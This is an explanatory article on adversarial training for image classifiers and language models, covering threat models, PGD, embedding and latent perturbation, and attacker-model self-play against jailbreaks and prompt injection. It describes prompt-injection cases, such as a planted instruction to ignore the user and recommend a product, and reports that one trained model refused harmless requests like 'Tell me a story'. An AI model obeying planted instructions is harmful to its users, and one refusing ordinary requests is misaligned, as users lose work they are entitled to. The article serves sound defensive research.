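# Adversarial training: robustness against manipulated inputs and its effect on factual reliability

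## Manipulated inputs, robustness and factual errors

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers collect or generate inputs that cause a model to fail, pair each one with the behaviour they want instead, and train the model on the pairs. This desired behaviour, called the training target, can be a correct answer, a refusal, or continuing with the user's task. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "stop sign". Developers now also use it on language models, which generate text, and on vision-language models, which generate text about pictures.

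Language models also give false answers to questions that nobody has manipulated. Whether adversarial training reduces these errors is disputed, and research on attacks mostly doesn't address the question. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy" beyond the scope of that research.

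### What counts as an attack

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a model fail. A blurred photograph or a badly spelled question can also make a model fail, but it is an ordinary input unless someone chose or altered it for that purpose. Researchers call test results on ordinary inputs "clean" results.

Manipulated inputs were a problem before today's models. By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters that had learned which words were typical of spam. About a decade later, researchers found that changing an image's pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice could change how a neural network classified it.

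Evaluating a model's robustness requires first specifying the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this specification, called the threat model, into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For some attackers any mistake will do, while a malware author needs the model to classify a malicious program as harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's full inner workings, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. The paper advises assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since developers can't count on keeping it secret. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

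For images, a perturbation budget, written ε, usually limits what an attacker can do. The attacker may replace an image x with any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Under the most common measure of distance, this means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A standard setting is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel value by up to eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255 and leaves the picture looking much the same. For text, the limits take other forms, such as how many words the attacker may change or how many attempts they get. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, alongside knowledge and budget.

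Once the threat model is fixed, researchers can measure three things. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when an attacker can alter every input within the limits of the threat model. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports clean accuracy and robust accuracy side by side on a public leaderboard of image classifiers. One early leader, tested on small photographs in ten categories with ε = 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The attacks overturned about 28% of the answers the model had got right. The 66.56% is an upper bound, because testers cannot feasibly check every permitted change to an image. They run the strongest attacks they have, and a better attack may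 later lower the figure.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or objectives. A 10% success rate for an attacker with one attempt and no inside knowledge may be a worse result for the defender than a 40% rate for an attacker with full access and days of computing time.

Testing with random noise cannot replace testing against an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, likewise cautions that evidence of resistance to random corruption is not evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker. A system that withstands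 a determined attacker should also withstand random disturbances to inputs it otherwise handles correctly, but this gives much less assurance about questions it gets wrong without any disturbance.

### The main kinds of manipulation

The classic attack on images is to make small changes to pixels, and the nearest equivalent in text is word substitution. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model must label film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker changes "happy" to "jovial" in a sentence of praise. The meaning stays the same, so the label should not change.

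A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, and the attacker is the person who types it. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user, who is usually the victim. This works because the application combines untrusted text and trusted instructions into a single input. Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation are exposed to prompt injection by design, because they fetch documents and pass them to the model along with the question.

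An attacker can also give the model false information without altering its instructions, by building a false premise into a question or placing a false document among the material the model reads.

Only some of these attacks aim to make a model produce false statements. A jailbreak can succeed with a fully accurate answer, and the accuracy may be what makes the answer dangerous. Jailbreak resistance and truthfulness are therefore separate measurements, though they may be related.

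### False statements and missing answers

A hallucination is a fluent output that states something false or unsupported as if it were true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that counts any response outside the set of acceptable responses to a query, which includes failures to follow instructions as well as false claims.

More useful here is a division drawn by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A factuality error contradicts established facts about the world; their example is a model crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error contradicts, or lacks support in, the text or image the model was working from. In their example the source passage has the Nile rising in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary has it rising in mountain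 ranges. (Huang and colleagues also file ignored instructions and slips of logic under faithfulness. The narrower sense, agreement with the supplied material, is the one that matters for comparing attacks with ordinary errors.)

A model can also decline to answer, either because it does not know the answer (abstention) or because the request is harmful (refusal). A careless grader can confuse the two, since both may begin with "I can't", but they require different skills. Good abstention depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Good refusal depends on recognising harm, which a poorly calibrated model can still do well.

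### One question in five forms

Take a question with a settled answer: what is the capital of Australia?

A plainly worded question about the capital of Australia is an ordinary input. The correct response is "Canberra". "Sydney" is a factuality error, and "I don't know" is an abstention, which is unhelpful in this case but not false.

Someone might reword "What is the capital of Australia?" as "Which city houses Australia's national government?" The correct answer is still Canberra, and "Sydney" is still a factuality error. If the model answers the original question correctly, the error is also a robustness failure, because the model could recall the fact but failed when the wording changed. The reworded question is adversarial if a tester tried two hundred phrasings and kept the one that failed, but not if a user happened to phrase it that way.

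The question "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" contains a false premise, and a good response corrects it. The grading instructions in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) give credit for correcting the premise, rejecting it or suitably reframing the question, but none for answering as if it were true. A model that gives reasons for choosing Sydney has made a factual error by going along with the user.

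False premises often come from honest confusion. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, hand-labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13% of them. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that such questions are not rare. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that recent models that reason at length before answering still failed to challenge 26–42% of false presuppositions.

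A model may also receive the plain question together with a false document, such as a web page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The correct response depends on what the user wants. If the user wants to know the capital, the model should answer Canberra and mention that the page names a different city. Answering "Sydney" would be a factuality error, even though it is faithful to the page. If the user wants to know which city *the page* names, the correct answer is Sydney, and "Canberra" would be a faithfulness error even though it is the real capital. On this input, training that rewards a model for sticking to its documents conflicts with training that rewards it for distrusting them.

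Finally, suppose the question comes with an accurate page in which an outsider has planted an instruction to ignore the user's question and recommend a product. The model should ignore the instruction and answer "Canberra". If it recommends the product instead, the prompt injection has succeeded. This is a security failure, and it is also a factual error only if the planted instruction makes the model assert something false. If the model refuses to answer at all, it resists the attack but leaves the user without an answer.

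### What improvement on attacks can hide

The figures below are invented. They show a model before adversarial training and four possible outcomes afterwards, tested on 1,000 ordinary questions and on 1,000 manipulated versions of them.

| Invented figures | Attacked: wrong | Ordinary: correct | Ordinary: abstained | Ordinary: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 550 | 800 | 50 | 150 |
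| After: ordinary errors unchanged | 240 | 800 | 50 | 150 |
| After: more ordinary errors | 240 | 780 | 50 | 170 |
| After: fewer errors, more abstention | 240 | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| After: fewer errors, more correct answers | 240 | 850 | 50 | 100 |

Reporting only the first column of numbers would make all four outcomes look equally successful, though they are quite different for users. The model with more ordinary errors gains 31 percentage points of accuracy on attacked questions and loses 2 on ordinary ones, so its overall error rate falls only if attacks make up more than about 6% of the questions it receives. If one question in a hundred is an attack, the model makes more mistakes than it did before adversarial training.

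The central question is how adversarial training affects the last column and, if the errors there fall, whether correct answers or abstentions replace them. Transfer is an improvement on inputs or failures that the training did not target.

Wang and colleagues tested methods for catching false premises and found that methods that did better on false-premise questions tended to do worse on questions whose premises were true. The problem was in the fact-checking step. With no documents to consult, one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions about cancer but accepted only 18 of 116 true ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted the scores by their 13% estimate, simply asking the question did best overall. Most of the methods were prompts and checking pipelines, and only one involved training on false-premise questions, so the results show more about the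 need for careful measurement than about adversarial training.

An older case is less clear. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found that the one from November 2023 was the best at resisting jailbreaks but, in two of three tasks, the worst at picking true answers over hallucinated ones. They suspected a side effect of new safety systems but could not inspect the model. The same version also scored 18.9% on unaltered film reviews with two possible labels, where random guessing would give about 50%. That score suggests the model was ignoring the required answer format, which Liu and colleagues did observe, at least as much as it suggests the model was misjudging the reviews.

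### Test sets with "adversarial" in the description

Four test sets recur in this debate. TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), has 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. FEVER, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), has 185,445 claims made by altering Wikipedia sentences, which a system must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Li, Du and colleagues (2023), introduced POPE, which tests faithfulness to images with yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an unaltered picture.

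The word "adversarial" is used in connection with all four benchmarks, but rarely in its security sense. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues wrote questions, discarded those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. POPE's "adversarial" questions name absent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture, such as a mouse beside a laptop and keyboard, and selecting them involves no attack on the model under test. FEVER's successor task did include claims written to fool existing systems, as *CFEVER* (2024) recounts. ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), is a counterpart for image classification, with 7,500 real photographs that were chosen because they fooled ResNet-50 classifiers.

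In each case, someone chose the hard examples in advance and then fixed the list. For any later model, these are difficult but ordinary inputs, because nobody searched for that model's weak points. A higher score on TruthfulQA is therefore evidence that a model repeats fewer misconceptions, but not evidence of robust accuracy. A model can score well on it and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

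The scoring rules need the same care. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, a model that replies "No comment" to all 817 questions is perfectly truthful, so they score informativeness separately. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and left 35.0% unattempted. GPT-4o scores higher if only correct answers count, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.38 of the credit for a correct one. Some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

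## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training grew out of a study of attacks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network give it a label they chose. They succeeded on every picture they tried. Random noise did far less harm. One network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly make them out, but it classified none correctly after much fainter targeted changes.

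The same researchers then kept a pool of the altered pictures, regularly swapped in new ones, and mixed the pool into the normal training data. A small digit-reading network trained this way misread fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test images. A network of the same size misread 1.6% with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This first experiment suggested that adversarial training could also improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, though the task was small and easy.

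The search for adversarial examples was slow because each picture needed its own long optimisation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced this optimisation with a single calculation, which made adversarial training practical. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) then wrote the whole procedure as one optimisation problem, and most later methods are variations on it.

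### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y little probability for the input x. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this calculation:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and E is the average over the training data. For images, S is usually every change within the perturbation budget ε. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

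In practice, the two parts alternate. For each batch, the training program holds the weights fixed while it searches for damaging changes to the images. It then holds those changes fixed and takes a normal training step on the altered images, with the original labels as the target. The next batch needs a fresh search because the training step has changed the weights.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding the input changes fixed during the weight update, even though a slightly different network would have led to a different attack. If the attack has found the exact maximum of the loss, a step that lowers the loss on that worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neural network training meets neither condition. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

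Each altered image keeps the label of the original image, and nobody labels it again. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the procedure to a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The budget ε therefore has to be small enough that the copied label is still correct. This form of adversarial training adds no new information about the world, because it only extends each training input's label to the region around that input. If the original label is wrong, the error spreads too.

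### Searching for the worst input

The quick calculation that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced is the fast gradient sign method. It begins by running the image through the network and computing the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally shows how the loss depends on each weight, can equally show how it depends on each pixel. The method keeps only the sign of that dependence, up or down, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

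x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker changes every pixel by the full amount allowed because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Changing a pixel that has little effect doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

One big step finds the worst input only if the loss is roughly linear across the permitted region. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear in this sense. The attack works well, but later measurements contradict that explanation. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a path in the fast-gradient direction crosses significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction.

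Training on one-step attacks alone can also fail. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images these attacks produce. It did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to multi-step attacks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
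2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train on the result.

The formula for one round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the "projection", the pulling back in step 4. For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used the standard budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Seven steps in one direction would move a pixel by 14/255, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget.

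To test how close PGD gets to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues took a few images and started the search from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. This is decent evidence that another gradient-based search would not find a much worse input, though it can't rule out a rare, isolated one that gradients don't lead to.

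The network also has to be big enough. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task from ordinary images. Separating whole regions around the training images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Researchers run the same pixel search on vision-language models, with a loss computed on the text the model generates.

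### A linear example

A classifier with two inputs can illustrate how adversarial training changes weights. Suppose it multiplies the inputs by the weights (2, −1), adds the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.4), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the output is "yes".

Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.25. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first input, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The worst input is (0.25, 0.65), which scores 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, so the answer flips to "no". The fast gradient sign method finds exactly this input because the model is linear, as the method assumes.

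The general rule follows in two lines. A change δ alters the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term can fall to −ε|wᵢ| and no lower, so the worst-case score is

w · x − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whatever the input. In the example, that is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. This reduction grows with the number of numbers in the input. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. With an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift the score by about 9.6 without changing any number by more than about 3% of its range.

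Suppose "yes" is correct and a training step raises the score by adding 0.4 times the input to the weights. The result depends on whether the step uses the original input or the worst one.

| | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Score on original input | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (2, −1) | 3.00 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| After a step on the original input | (2.2, −0.84) | 3.04 | 0.764 | 0.004 |
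| After a step on the worst input | (2.1, −0.74) | 2.84 | 0.754 | 0.044 |

The ordinary training step and the adversarial one raise the ordinary score by about the same amount. The ordinary step does this partly by making the weights larger overall, which lets an attacker change the score more with the same manipulation, while the adversarial step makes the weights smaller.

Over a whole training set, a weight improves the worst-case margin only if its input favours the correct answer by more than ε on average. Otherwise it reduces the margin, and training pushes it towards zero. This happens even if the input helps predict the correct answer, which is one basis for the argument that robustness reduces accuracy.

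L1 weight decay, an older technique, also penalizes the sum of absolute weights, but it applies the penalty constantly. In adversarial training the penalty is part of the loss, so it fades once the model classifies attacked examples correctly by a comfortable margin. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained successfully with ε = 0.25, whereas an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network with over 5% errors on its training data.

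In a deep network, no single formula gives the damage from a perturbation, because each pixel's influence changes from one region of the input space to the next. But unlike a linear network, a deep network can keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different labels.

### Why text is harder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't make the word "capital" 3% more like "city", the way they could make a pixel 3% brighter. There may be no token in the direction the gradient indicates, so the attacker has to try combinations of tokens instead of following the gradient. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

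Small edits can also change the right answer. Deleting two letters from "What is the capital of Australia?" makes it a question about Austria. A training program that copied the old label would then teach the model that the capital of Austria is Canberra. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that a word's meaning depends on its context, so it is unclear how to generate edits that keep the label correct without having people check them.

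Searching over real tokens is possible but takes a lot of computation. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests the candidates on the model. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues used it to build R2D2, a training method that attaches adversarial endings to harmful requests and mainly trains the model to refuse them. Training on short endings can reduce the computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and practical evidence from Fu and colleagues that this also protects against much longer endings, with the protected length growing as the square of the trained length.

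### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Because these numbers can change by small amounts, Zhu and colleagues altered the embeddings instead of the text. Their method, FreeLB, starts from a small random perturbation and runs the model K times on each batch. Each run yields two gradients. FreeLB immediately uses one to make the perturbation more damaging and stores the other, which shows how to improve the weights. After K runs, it averages the stored gradients and updates the weights once.

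FreeLB uses the weight gradients from all the intermediate steps, which standard PGD training doesn't use. This lets it train on K versions of every sentence with about as much computation as one PGD search. The "free" in its name refers to this saving, but the method still takes more computation than ordinary training.

FreeLB trains a model to give the correct answer to a task, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve results on ordinary text rather than security, and they got modest gains.

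Chatbots need a different set-up, because the failure to prevent is a harmful reply and not a wrong label. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), by Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. Over ten steps, the inner search adjusts the embeddings of the request to make the harmful answer *more* likely. This is a targeted attack, which aims at one particular bad output instead of any mistake. The weight update then lowers the sum of two terms:

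−log P(refusal | attacked request) + log P(harmful answer | attacked request)

The "toward" term rewards a fixed refusal ("Sorry, I can't do that."), and the "away" term penalises the harmful answer. CAT sets cut-offs for both terms because training could otherwise keep lowering the away term indefinitely by making an already improbable answer even less probable.

It isn't obvious that training on perturbed embeddings helps against real prompts, because attackers can usually enter only text. Swapping one word for another normally moves the embedding much further than a small ε allows. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to only 5–10% of the average size of an embedding, so real word swaps mostly lie outside the region that the training covers. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no text can produce, but this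 isn't true if ε rules out most word swaps.

Training on embedding perturbations still seems to protect models against token attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without attacks, the model became no more robust, so the gain came from the perturbations. In variants of one small model, resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to token attacks had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value fits a sample of about four models, so this is weak evidence. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves that, in a simplified kind of model, training with larger embedding perturbations tightens the bound on the damage that token attacks can do. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with some attacks made of real text, so it relies less on protection carrying over from one kind of attack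 to the other.

### Perturbing internal activations

The embeddings pass through dozens of layers, each of which outputs a set of numbers called activations. Latent adversarial training adds a perturbation δ to these activations. If f stands for the early layers and g for the rest, the model normally computes g(f(x)), and under attack it computes g(f(x) + δ).

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this to jailbreaks. Like CAT, the method uses triples of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. PGD searches for perturbations that steer the model towards the harmful answer, and the weight update trains the model to refuse despite them. The attack perturbs four layers spread through the network, each with its own budget, and only at the positions that hold the request. An untargeted version,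 which only pushes the model away from the refusal, did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

Sheshadri and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis that later layers represent ideas more abstractly than the input does. Thousands of wordings of a request may lead to similar activations, so one perturbation of those activations might substitute for many prompts.

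Early experiments on images gave conflicting results about perturbing a network's activations instead of its input. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for higher layers significantly more useful in training than examples for the input. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks whose activations have no upper limit learned to make them very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Networks can't do this with pixels, which have a fixed range. A perturbation budget is therefore harder to interpret for activations than for pixels, and there is no standard budget for activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a budget of 6.0 and 16 search steps, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used 2.0 and 8 steps, on different models.

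Adversarial training can also teach responses other than refusal. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* trains models to answer safely without leaking protected information. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses statements from a personality questionnaire. The perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the training rewards answers that fit the desired character.

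### Training against an attacker model

A second language model can write the attacks as real text that a person might type, and it can invent new approaches as the old ones stop working. *MART* (2023) was an early example. In each of several rounds, one model wrote harmful prompts, and developers retrained the target model to respond safely to them.

Google used a variant to protect its Gemini models against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how developers built the training data:

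1. They created varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, with simulated private data for an attacker to steal.
2. Automated attackers wrote instructions to hide in the material that the tools returned, and developers collected those that worked.
3. For each successful attack, Gemini produced a new response with an explicit warning in its prompt. A filter kept only the responses that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked.

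The developers then fine-tuned Gemini on the attacked conversations paired with the good responses. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. They kept some tools out of the training data to test whether what the model learned carried over to those tools.

Attack data collected once becomes less useful over time, because the model learns the attacks in it and attackers switch to new ones. Self-play addresses this by training the attacker and the defender together. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a defender trained alongside an evolving attacker was about 17% safer than one trained against a fixed attacker.

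In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained an attacker model and a defender model in turn, switching every ten steps and freezing one while the other learned. A third model scored how fully each reply carried out the harmful request, from 0 to 1. The attacker's reward was that score, and the defender's was one minus the score. The researchers trained the attacker alone first, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, and an untrained attacker left the defender with little to learn from. To keep the defender from fooling the scorer by switching languages, they gave it no reward for a reply to an English request if more than 30% of the reply's letters were outside the Latin alphabet.

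OpenAI has done this on the largest scale so far made public. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model trained against many defenders at once, mainly on prompt injection. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place to hide the attack, such as one search result or one email.
2. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, sees what happens and revises.
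3. It submits a final version. Automatic checks give it no reward if it broke the rules, for instance by altering something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
6. Both models update their weights.

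OpenAI then mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the training of GPT-5.6.

The variety of the attacks limits how well these loops work. The Microsoft attacker came to rely on a narrow set of tricks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this is why their defender remained weak against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing when they trained an attacker against a single defender. Using many defenders with different weaknesses reduced it, because no single trick worked on all of them.

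### What each target teaches

All of these methods reward a model for behaving well under attack, but they define good behaviour differently, so their effects on factual accuracy could differ too.

When the training target is the correct answer, as in image classifiers and FreeLB, the model learns to give the same answer when the input changes slightly. This is the right training for a model that can name Canberra as the capital of Australia when the question is worded one way but not another. If the model has never learned the capital, only the label in the training data can help, and ordinary training would provide that too.

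CAT's toward and away terms reward the model for recognising a harmful request and declining it. The refusal targets contain no facts, and neither term rewards the model for knowing about the world, so any change in how often it misstates facts would be a side effect.

The model may also learn to refuse based on the wrong feature of the prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused harmful requests when they were blunt and answered them when they were polite. Most harmful requests in its training data were commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

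Carrying on with the user's task comes closer to factual accuracy. When the task is a question with a checkable answer, OpenAI's set-up rewards the defender only if it answers correctly despite the planted text. But the model can earn this reward by learning to ignore *instructions* in the material it reads, without learning to doubt *claims*. When GPT-Red replaces an image in a document-reading task, it must preserve the facts the defender needs. The defender can therefore trust everything the image states about the user's question and still earn full reward, so it would need training examples with false documents to learn to reject them.

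### Compute and ordinary performance

Most of the extra computation goes into the inner search. A model rewarded only for refusing can succeed by refusing everything, so training also needs something to offset this incentive.

| Method | Cost of the attacks | Protection for ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (Goodfellow and colleagues) | One extra gradient computation per image | Half of the loss comes from clean images |
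| PGD on small photographs (Mądry and colleagues) | Seven gradient computations per image | A wider network; no clean images in the loss |
| FreeLB | K runs of the model per batch in place of one | The target is the correct answer to an ordinary task |
| R2D2 | 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per attack | An extra loss term on ordinary data |
| CAT | 10 forward and 10 backward passes per attack | An extra loss term on ordinary conversations |
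| Latent training (Sheshadri and colleagues) | About 9 times the compute of plain refusal training, including embedding attacks | Ordinary conversations, or a penalty for drifting from the original model |
| Self-play (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A second model to train and a third to keep score | Harmless requests, with a reward for helpful replies |
| GPT-Red | A separate training run about as large as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model | Ordinary tasks in the training mix; reward requires finishing the user's task |

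A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes the gradients. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran FreeLB with K = 3, so even this efficient method roughly triples the computation. That increase can deter people from using it. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a contest on logical reasoning, dropped FreeLB when moving to a larger model because a lighter method had scored the same on the smaller one.

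Attacking embeddings instead of tokens greatly reduced the compute needed for adversarial training of chatbots. On the same graphics processor, one weight update took about 26 minutes with R2D2, which attacks tokens, and 3.2 seconds with CAT, which attacks embeddings, although R2D2's batches held four times as many examples. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that CAT needed at least 299 times less compute over the whole training. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated that R2D2 used about 6,558 times as much compute as plain refusal training, while their own method used 9 times as much. Methods that use attacker models again require a lot of compute, but developers can reuse a trained attacker on the next model.

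The safeguards work in two main ways. One is to mix in clean data, which gives the model ordinary examples to keep getting right. The TRADES loss for image classifiers separates the two aims more explicitly, with one term for clean accuracy and another for stable predictions. The other way is to keep the new model close to the original. Developers run both models on harmless prompts and penalise differences between their predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results from this penalty than from mixing in conversations. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses both methods, with half as much weight on the penalty as on each of the other terms. CAPO, a variant of CAT, needs no ordinary data. It trains the model only until its preference for the refusal over the harmful answer exceeds the original model's by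 a set amount.

A KL penalty that ties a model to its old behaviour limits both damage to its ordinary answers and improvement in them, so it preserves old mistakes. If the original model gave "Sydney" a high probability as the capital of Australia, a penalty on that question would favour keeping that probability high.

Developers then check ordinary performance with standard tests, but the format of a test can affect its results. Chatbots receive each message inside a template that marks who is speaking. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that researchers had been measuring safety with this template and general knowledge without it. The R2D2 model kept respectable knowledge scores without the template, but it often refused harmless requests when the template was on, as it is for every real user.

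## How much robustness it gives

Adversarial training provides substantial but incomplete protection, and the amount depends on the attacker used in the test. The clearest figures are for image classifiers, because researchers in that field settled on a standard threat model early.

### Image classifiers

The main leaderboard on RobustBench uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255.

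| Network (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best network of the same design as the undefended one | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry's two scores differ by 20 percentage points, so attacks overturn about one in five of its correct answers. Its clean accuracy is only about a point below the undefended network's, but this understates the loss from the defense, because the top entry is a much larger network and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. The best defended network with the same design as the undefended one lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, even with 20 million extra images.

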